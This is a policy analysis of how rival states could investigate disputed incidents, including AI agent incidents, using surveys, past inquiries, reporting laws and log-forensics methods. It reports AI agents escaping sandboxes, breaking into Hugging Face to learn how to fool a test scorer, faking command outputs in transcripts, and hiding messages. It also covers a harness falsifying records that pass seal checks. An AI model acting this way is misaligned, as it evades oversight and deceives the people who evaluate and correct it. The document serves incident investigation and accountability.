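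In the first experiment, denials reduced support for air strikes by 22 per cent. Doubt about who was responsible explained about a third of the overall effect for Iran and 60 per cent for Qatar, presumably because Americans found a friendlier country's denial more plausible. Denials also reduced people's worry that the United States would lose face if it did nothing. An earlier experiment, about an explosion at a NATO base, found no significant difference between the effects of a Russian denial and a Russian admission, so the effect of denials may depend on the scenario.

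In the third experiment, which matters most for investigators, evidence from several independent sources removed most of the benefit of lying, although Iran's denial still made people less certain. In the clearing case, before publishing a joint report, B's government should therefore expect that persuading its public of A's guilt could increase the pressure to retaliate.

#### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks leave more room for doubt, and the results are less consistent. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) surveyed 2,025 Americans and found them less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain. Respondents were more likely to give the benefit of the doubt to allies than to rivals. In another experiment, with a scenario close to the clearing failure, researchers told some of their 2,000 American respondents that hackers had caused an uncontrolled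 transfer of money out of the country's banks. It made no appreciable difference whether intelligence officials said that Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved.

The two results may be compatible. Many people would not notice the gap between "probably" and "almost certainly", and Americans give rivals like Russia little benefit of the doubt. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) similarly argues that citizens who lack information after a cyberattack tend to blame familiar enemies. B's public would probably suspect A, its old rival, before anyone had examined the logs.

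In the bank experiment, support for sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack and air strikes each rose by about six points when respondents read that both main American parties backed the attribution. If that holds elsewhere, B's government would do better to show the opposition the evidence than to word its attribution more strongly.

Leal and Musgrave (2022), in *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, found that Democrats and Republicans both responded much more favourably to independent experts' judgments about a cyberattack than to those of the intelligence agencies. Krebs found that the institution mattered little, but her respondents were judging their own country's soldiers, whereas Leal and Musgrave's were judging a foreign attacker. Independent experts may therefore help B's government convince its own citizens without doing much to convince A's.

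Victims may not welcome outside investigators either. For *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, Chapman and Chaudoin (2017) ran a survey experiment on the International Criminal Court in Kyrgyzstan, which had recently been through civil violence. They argue that people close to the events can be wary of an investigation whether they are on the side of the perpetrators or the victims.

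### What neither surveys nor past cases can show

All these experiments measure what members of the public say about a short, mostly invented story. A foreign ministry has its own intelligence and can reject a report it privately believes. Bloch and McManus expect officials in the attacked country to be less uncertain than the public but at least as worried about reputation. They also expect third countries to use any doubt as an excuse to stay out. They did not test either prediction on officials. Most respondents were Americans, who can vote out a government that ignores them. State A's citizens might not be able to do that.

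Past cases involve real governments, but comparing them is misleading because states agree more readily to easy inquiries. Suppose there are 100 disputes, half mild and half grave, and governments settle 80 per cent of the mild ones and 20 per cent of the grave ones whether or not they investigate jointly. They agree to investigate jointly in 40 of the mild disputes and 10 of the grave ones. They will then settle 34 of the 50 disputes they investigated jointly, or 68 per cent, but only 16 of the other 50, or 32 per cent. Joint investigation would seem to have doubled the settlement rate when it had no effect on it.

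The *Red Crusader* inquiry may have succeeded partly because the dispute was between two allies. The UN, by contrast, often sends missions to the worst conflicts, where any report would meet resistance, so the missions' poor record may reflect the disputes they were given. Bloch and McManus point out that the effect of denials is also hard to judge from history, because leaders are most likely to deny an attack when they expect the denial to work.

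Flight 007 is a fairer comparison because ICAO investigated the crash twice, first without the flight recorders and then with them. The recorders clearly made the second findings firmer, but Russia may have accepted those findings only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

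## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, and who could check them

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outside researchers were reading the agents' records within three weeks, whereas investigators waited almost ten years for the recorders from Flight 007. But OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove passages from their report. AI companies also held much of the evidence about two other recent incidents, a breach of an Australian government website and a spying campaign that Anthropic blamed on China.

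### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and by 11 July were inside Hugging Face's systems.

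Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July and that staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

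For four days after the victim went public, the company responsible did not know it was responsible. A similar delay could be dangerous between rival states, because State A's government might ask the company about the clearing failure, receive an honest but mistaken denial, and pass it on to State B as fact.

#### METR's investigation

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had expected to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

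The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, and collaboration between agents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the incident.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff. To see whether transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. ICAO had checked the Flight 007 tapes against other records in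 a similar way, but some of those records came from other governments, whereas OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test without being caught. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon worked out how to generate the correct code another way, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their results.

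Other accounts of the motive differ slightly. Hugging Face thought the intruders were after the test's answers, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. OpenAI also lists the search for solutions as a primary cause, though it describes the agents' worries about the scorer too. Either motive could have left much the same traces on Hugging Face's computers, so the investigators needed the agents' written reasoning to tell the two motives apart.

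Rival governments would care more about the agents' instructions. METR's evidence indicated that all or nearly all the attackers had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks and had been told to use only the specified weakness. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. This is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but a hostile government could reply that OpenAI had supplied the transcripts.

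#### What METR could not check

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had closed off access to the model after the incident, so the researchers could not query it or run it again under different conditions.

The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been leaving one another messages since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July. The agreement also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how much damage was done, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own inquiry was.

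Some of the agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had faked the output of a command. The examples METR found were all small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out better forgeries. METR also thought it unlikely, but possible, that agents had altered the message board. By 19 July the agents had administrator control of computers that ran the board, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day.

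The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. It made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Investigators with more time could at least have repeated the analysis with another company's model.

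OpenAI could delete any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also admitted to a weakness of any inquiry that depends on the goodwill of the company being investigated. It had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and this had affected its judgment calls during drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

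METR still saw more raw evidence than the joint team in Wuhan did, and METR's report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR wanted all AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

#### OpenAI's account and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's technical report covers some of what METR could not, including warnings the company had missed. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents overloaded the software service that carried their messages. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate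 the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate OpenAI without its permission. He opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, California's legal powers revealed many more incidents than the company's voluntary reports.

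Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

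A list of 80 earlier incidents would help State B show that State A's authorities had known of a danger and failed to act. But B's prosecutors could not easily enforce a subpoena against a company in A.

Journalists have also revealed an incident that crossed a border. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

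### The Medicare data portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

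OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

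OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia could test the flaw with help from its own specialists. Testing showed that a break-in was possible, but it did not show everything the agent had done once inside.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in late September. He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported that he also ordered a forensic investigation. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems might have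 been affected.

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reported his anger at the delay. His government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Australia is an American ally and OpenAI had admitted the intrusion, so its government had little reason to suspect an American spying operation. A rival that discovered the same intrusion in July would have had no such admission, and if OpenAI had not written until September, the company's explanation would have looked like a cover story.

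### Claude and a Chinese spying campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty companies and government agencies in several countries, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. China denied involvement.

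Anthropic investigated the campaign and had also made the tool used in it. It published a report on the stages of the campaign and what Claude had done in each, but left out the technical traces that other organisations could have looked for on their own networks, and did not explain why it blamed China. Security researchers criticised both omissions. Some also doubted that the attack had been as automated as Anthropic said, because Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or made up passwords.

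Anthropic could see the instructions the hackers typed into Claude, so its evidence was probably stronger on how they used Claude than on who employed them. China had nothing specific to respond to, and other governments had to rely on either an American company's account or China's denial.

### What reporting laws give a government

Laws can require companies to report incidents, but most of the new AI laws do so only in narrow circumstances, and the reports go to the regulator that the law names.

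| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets two to fifteen days | The EU's AI Office |
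| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; for imminent danger, a suitable public authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight |
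| China's cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025 | Serious harm to networks or data, whether or not AI was involved | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other operators | Regulators, and also the police for critical infrastructure |

None of these rules requires a government to tell a foreign rival about an incident. EU members must report serious incidents to the European Commission, and California may share reports with the federal government. A company may still have to report abroad if it does business there, as American companies that offer their most capable models in Europe must do to the AI Office. Such duties do little to help the United States and China learn about each other's incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models directly in mainland China.

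When xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, in December 2025, there was no duty to share information about it. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok while Britain, France, India, Brazil and others acted separately. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal. These governments broadly agreed that the images were harmful but had no common channel for dealing with them.

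The triggers also leave gaps, because the EU law and SB 53 mostly require harm to have happened before a company must report (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, 2026). Nobody died in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, so most of SB 53's triggers do not seem to cover them. The paper identifies deception of the developer as the only SB 53 trigger that applies without confirmed harm. Agents that faked their own transcripts might meet it, though lawyers could argue over whether fooling a test scorer counts as deception.

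The company in the clearing case might not have to report either. Its lawyers could argue that a two-day stoppage falls outside the EU definition because it was not "irreversible". California's threshold for catastrophic harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and late wages are not injuries or property damage.

B's banks might have a clearer duty to report if B had rules like the EU's for financial firms. Those rules use measurable tests, including whether a failure lasted more than 24 hours or affected more than 100,000 clients. B's regulator would then receive a prompt report on the damage. A's regulator might receive one on the agent, but neither regulator would have to share its report with the other.

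A shared form would at least make such reports easier to compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover details such as the system involved and the harm it caused. Using the framework is voluntary, and it gives no one the right to see the evidence behind an answer. Governments would also have to agree on what to report. Earlier OECD work found that laws and databases differed on whether an incident had to cause actual harm and whether near misses counted.

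### When to tell other countries

Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They borrowed from rules on disease outbreaks, aviation, nuclear accidents and finance. The table applies their criteria to the clearing failure.

| Criterion | Question | The clearing failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause it? | B suspects so but needs the company's log to confirm it |
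| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as a military matter? | Not if a private company ran the agent |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? | Yes, if the agent acted on its own |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Perhaps only the company knows |
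| 5. Harm | Has a recognised harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Open to argument |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries? | Yes, because the agent runs in A |
| 7. Irreversibility | Has permanent damage in one country affected others? | Probably not |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? | The harm was real, but other countries' banks may use the same agent |

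Officials work through the questions in order, then escalate an incident if it needs international coordination, send an alert if other countries should know about it, or discard it. They escalate any case that meets the third criterion immediately, without waiting for anyone to confirm harm. International health rules similarly require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

The team left intent out of the criteria because officials rarely know at first whether anyone meant to cause the harm, and they can decide whether to call another country without knowing. This is sensible for rivals, since A and B could start exchanging information before they agreed on whether the clearing failure was an attack.

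#### The ten test incidents

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and asked what officials would have known at each stage.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Spying with Claude; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; pro-Russian websites that planted false stories in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
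| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with an identifiable AI system, such as the spying campaign. They worked less well for large numbers of small harms. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, but no single image would have reached level 4, so the team had to treat them all as one pattern to justify escalation.

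The paper uses these cases to identify four weaknesses in existing rules. The rules require confirmed harm and usually judge each incident separately. Some use legal tests that a company cannot apply quickly, such as whether an incident infringed laws protecting fundamental rights. The rules also assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and such harm has no starting date to report. The paper suggests watching for abnormal changes in the rate of these signs, as banks do with fraud.

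The test covered only ten incidents, and the people who wrote the criteria also did the scoring. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged differently. The psychological harm and Grok cases both fell short of level 4 in every category of harm, but the team escalated them after looking at the total.

The discarded cases are more worrying for disputes between states. The team discarded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but in a disputed incident the other country may hold the proof. It discarded the Israeli case because existing rules exclude military uses. If A's military had run the agent that stopped B's payments, the same rules could exclude the incident from the system, even though B would then have the strongest reason to demand an explanation.

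#### Who has the information

Even with well-chosen criteria, someone has to notice that an incident meets them. Gomez and colleagues argue that reports should be compulsory because AI companies are usually the only ones able to see a danger early and have the least incentive to report it. However, Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

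The Hugging Face incident would have met the third criterion, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents on the message board in late May, six weeks before the attack. But the managers who handled the July outage did not know what the message board meant, so a legal duty to report a loss of control might not have led the company to report it in time to warn Hugging Face.

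## What evidence AI systems leave and how rivals could examine it

Even if the company in State A had reported the clearing failure within the hour and offered to open its files, investigators would still have to decide which files to ask for first and how far to trust them. They would also need to read the files without exposing the company's model to State B or exposing State B's banking systems to State A.

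### What an incident leaves behind

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to outside tools and usually writes the log. The evidence is spread among the people who run these parts and the people the agent harmed.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The company, and the customer who set the task | What someone asked the agent to do, and from which account | A spoken order leaves no entry; a thief may use a real employee's account |
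| Action log | The company | Which commands the agent sent, and in what order | The harness may leave things out; the company can edit or delete entries |
| Written reasoning | The company or the model's developer | How the agent seemed to interpret its task | It may not match what drove the behaviour |
| Model weights | The developer | Whether the model tends to behave this way or has a hidden trigger | The developer may hand over a different version |
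| Training records | The developer | Whether someone taught the model the behaviour | Methods of linking behaviour to training examples are approximate |
| Computing and network records | The data centre and network operators | When the agent ran, who logged in and what it connected to | Some of the data vanishes at once unless someone is recording it |
| The victim's logs | B and its banks | Which commands arrived and what they did | They do not show who gave the order; B could alter them |

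In the clearing case the company is also the developer, so it holds most of what B lacks. The instructions alone would not be enough. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups: how the developer built the agent, the circumstances the agent met (such as a web page with hidden instructions), and the agent's own errors. In this scheme, a user's instructions help explain only the circumstances, while the agent's reasoning, its actions and details such as timestamps help explain all three.

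*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the AI chips may not outlast a single request. The full text the model is working from, including any documents it has retrieved, is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Companies choose how long to keep ordinary logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. EU law will require logs to be kept for at least six months for high-risk systems (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). Iran kept the recorders of the Ukrainian airliner for six months before outsiders read them, so a dispute over access could easily continue after an agent's logs have been deleted. Before the two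 governments discuss who may examine the evidence, B should ask the company to stop deleting anything.

The weights and training records last for years, but outsiders can rarely get access to them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with a hypothetical AI adviser that steers a firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that used the adviser can reconstruct what happened on its own systems, but not inside the model. An outside regulator can show only that the harmful advice was systematic, and by the time it asks, the developer has updated the model. B would start in the regulator's position, except that it would also have its own damaged computers to examine.

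### The model's own account

Investigators can use an agent's written reasoning as evidence of why it acted. METR relied on it to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Ezell and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating instead.

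A line such as "this is a routine test of the payment system" would therefore do little to clear State A. The developer might have trained the model to write reassuring things, or an official might have disguised the order as a test. A written plan to stop B's payments would be more convincing, because the developer would have no reason to invent it, though an intruder might.

Asking the model afterwards why it acted would be worse. It would generate a new explanation from the records investigators gave it, and a fluent answer could repeat an error in the log.

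Engineers disagree about whether to keep an AI system's reasoning. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that companies save it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging system because it varies between models and may contain trade secrets, and because the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. For a disputed incident, the case for saving it is stronger, because investigators cannot recover unsaved reasoning later and can discount any saved reasoning they distrust.

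### Rerunning the agent

If investigators give the same agent the same task again, the result may differ even if every file is genuine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what can change: the model version, its settings, the randomness in its text generation, the documents it retrieves, the state of its tools, and how the supplier's computers route the request. The supplier may also have updated or retired the model without telling anyone.

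One proposal calls for a verifiable, timestamped link between an AI system's behaviour and the exact model and settings that produced it. Secure hardware can already prove that a given output came from a given model, but the main AI companies do not offer this through the interfaces their customers use, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

Reruns are better evidence of what an agent could do than of what it did. Investigators could change one thing at a time between reruns, for example by removing a suspicious document from the material the agent had read. If the agent issued the destructive commands only when the document was present, it would be more likely that the document had been used to hijack it.

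Reruns that show no fault would be weaker evidence than reruns that reproduce one, because an agent that goes wrong once in a thousand jobs has a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred reruns without a fault. A company that runs thousands of jobs a week should still expect faults from the same agent.

### How a sealed log works

A sealed log would reveal any later change or deletion if the company had begun sealing it before the incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their sealed log partly for disputes between organisations that have no intermediary they all trust.

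1. As the agent works, a program computes a digital fingerprint of each log entry. This is a short string that comes out differently if anyone changes a single character, and nobody can work back from it to the entry.
2. The program writes each entry's fingerprint into the next entry, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain.
3. At regular intervals the company combines the latest fingerprints into one and lodges it with an outsider, who records the time.
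4. After an incident, the company discloses the log, or only the entries in dispute.
5. Investigators recompute the fingerprints and compare the result with the one the outsider holds. If the two match, nobody has changed those entries since the company lodged the fingerprint.

The components used to seal records are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them from early methods of linking timestamps through to today's public log of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. In tests, the paper's prototype detected every edit, deletion and reordering. Recording fingerprints for 100,000 entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, cost just $2.30. The company can encrypt each entry separately, so it could let investigators read three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest secret.

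Storing the fingerprints with an outsider matters as much as the mathematics used to make them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company keeps them on its own systems, everyone still has to trust the company. Between rival states, the outsider should also be beyond the reach of A's government. The company could even lodge the fingerprints with B's banking regulator, because they reveal nothing about the contents of the log.

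Sealing cannot protect entries that an intruder writes after taking over the computer. Fingerprints deposited early enough would have protected the older messages on the board that OpenAI's agents used, but not anything the agents forged after taking control of its computers.

#### Unaltered but incomplete

A matching fingerprint shows that a log is unaltered, but not that it is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing a history in which the agent did only what its log records with one in which it also did something forbidden that the log omits. The log and its fingerprints are identical in both histories, so no test of them can tell which one happened. A sealed log can therefore provide stronger evidence against State A than for it. An authentic entry containing an order would refute the claim that nobody gave one, but a log without an order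 could not confirm that claim.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the seal's limits by making a harness falsify its own record during a run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. All 28 false records passed the seal check. An honest company's records can also be incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, failed to record some of the model's commands in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. For example, when the model sent several commands at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection.

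Careful reading was a poor way to detect altered records. When the researchers made one small change to each of 115 records, the most reliable AI reader noticed 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. A panel of people noticed 37 per cent. Comparing a record with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better. In one set of tests, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Yet none of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

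In the clearing case, B's traffic records are a second record of the commands that reached B. If B received forty commands and the log contains thirty-nine, either the log is incomplete or someone else sent the extra command. But B has no record of the instructions given to the agent. The data centre might have a copy, but if it is also in A, B may suspect that A's government pressured both companies.

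The company might also say it had lost the log. Zhao would then call the question undecidable and criticise the record-keeping separately. This approach is fair to a careless company but rewards a guilty one for deleting evidence, so B is unlikely to accept it.

### What a log without an order is worth

Suppose investigators at first think three explanations of the clearing failure are equally likely: A's government ordered it, an intruder hijacked the agent, or the agent acted without orders. The company then produces a log that shows no human order. The table gives an invented chance of seeing such a log under each explanation.

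| Explanation | A could have edited the log | The log was sealed and complete | The log was sealed, but an order could have bypassed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Hijacked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unordered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Total | 2.15 | 1.50 | 1.85 |
| New probability of "ordered" | 0.70 ÷ 2.15 = 32.6% | 0.05 ÷ 1.50 = 3.3% | 0.40 ÷ 1.85 = 21.6% |

Because the explanations start out equally likely, the new probability of each is the chance of finding this evidence if that explanation is true, divided by the sum of those chances across all the explanations. If A could have edited the log, the probability of "ordered" barely moves from 33%, since a guilty government would probably have removed the order. If the log was sealed and complete, the probability falls to about 3%. It isn't zero because someone could have worded the order as an ordinary task.

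The last column differs from the middle one only in assuming that an official could have given the order through a channel the sealed log does not cover. "Ordered" then falls only to about 22%, so most of the reassurance in the middle column comes from knowing that the log is complete.

Even with the best log, there is still a 33% chance that the agent was hijacked. An intruder's instructions might look like a human order in the log or be hidden in a document the agent read. To tell hijacking from malfunction, investigators would need login records and any documents the agent read.

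### How rivals could examine secret material

Most research on checking a rival's AI systems concerns future treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, examines how governments could enforce rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips. Investigating an incident is easier in that nobody has to prove that A has no secret data centres. But treaty inspectors can install their equipment before the activity they monitor, while incident investigators arrive afterwards, which makes their work harder.

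| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral facility | Computers that both sides have inspected run tests on secret material from each | A proposal | Both sides must trust the hardware |
| Joint inspectors | Experts from A and B run agreed tests at the company | Possible now, if A consents | Inspectors may learn secrets, and A controls the site |
| Secure hardware | A protected part of a computer runs the tests and releases only the results | Demonstrated between cooperating organisations | Someone with physical access can defeat it |
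| Interviews | Investigators question the company's staff | Possible now, if A consents | Staff may lie or fear their government |

#### A neutral facility

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together. The company would bring its log and model weights, and B would bring a copy of the clearing software and its own secret tests. The computers would check the company's material against fingerprints it had lodged earlier, run the tests, release only the agreed results and delete everything else. Nobody would see the other side's data. The French laboratory that read the Flight 007 recorders was also on neutral ground, but its staff and the states' representatives learned what was on the tapes.

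The earlier fingerprints are essential because without them, A could bring a better-behaved version of the model. The two sides would also have to test the hardware together, because a side testing it alone could tamper with it. Even then, nobody can fully inspect the structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. A facility for investigating incidents could be much smaller than one for verifying a treaty, since it would need to run only one model at a time. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the data would make a shared building unnecessary, but they are too slow to check how a company trained a large model, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

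#### Inspectors from both sides

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. They identify three difficulties in testing a rival's model: making sure it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and choosing tests that measure what matters.

A and B could agree on the kind of test without revealing the exact questions. If the company knew them in advance, it could train the model to behave well on those questions alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also raises this danger. Following the example of the OPCW's control samples, the inspectors could also include a model with a fault they had planted, to see whether their tests would find it.

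This approach works better when a private company ran the AI agent than when a military did. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, because states guard the details closely. If A's military had run the agent, B's inspectors would probably never get access to the computer.

#### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on, so the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software that is running, which each side can check before sending in its secrets. *Attestable Audits* (2025) described a prototype that tested Llama 3.1, an openly available model.

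*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and several partners went further in November 2026 by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's proprietary models, on dangerous requests that no model had seen before. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, encrypted the requests and evaluated the answers. The design aimed to keep the requests from Google and the model weights from AVERI.

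The demonstration relied too heavily on Google for rival states' purposes. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and provided the system that verified the chip's signed statement. Some of its software was also proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and accepted the risk. The protection depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not working together against a user. A Chinese investigator would have little reason to trust that Google would not do so with Intel and Nvidia, the American companies that supplied the chips. The test also used a small model that answered questions, whereas a rerun of the clearing failure would need an agent, its tools and a copy of B's system.

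Physical access is a more immediate problem. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reported that researchers had defeated the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers by placing a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot. The procedure takes three minutes, though the attacker must install the device and also control the operating system. A government that hosts the computer could do both, so enclaves would be safer inside a jointly guarded facility than on the company's premises.

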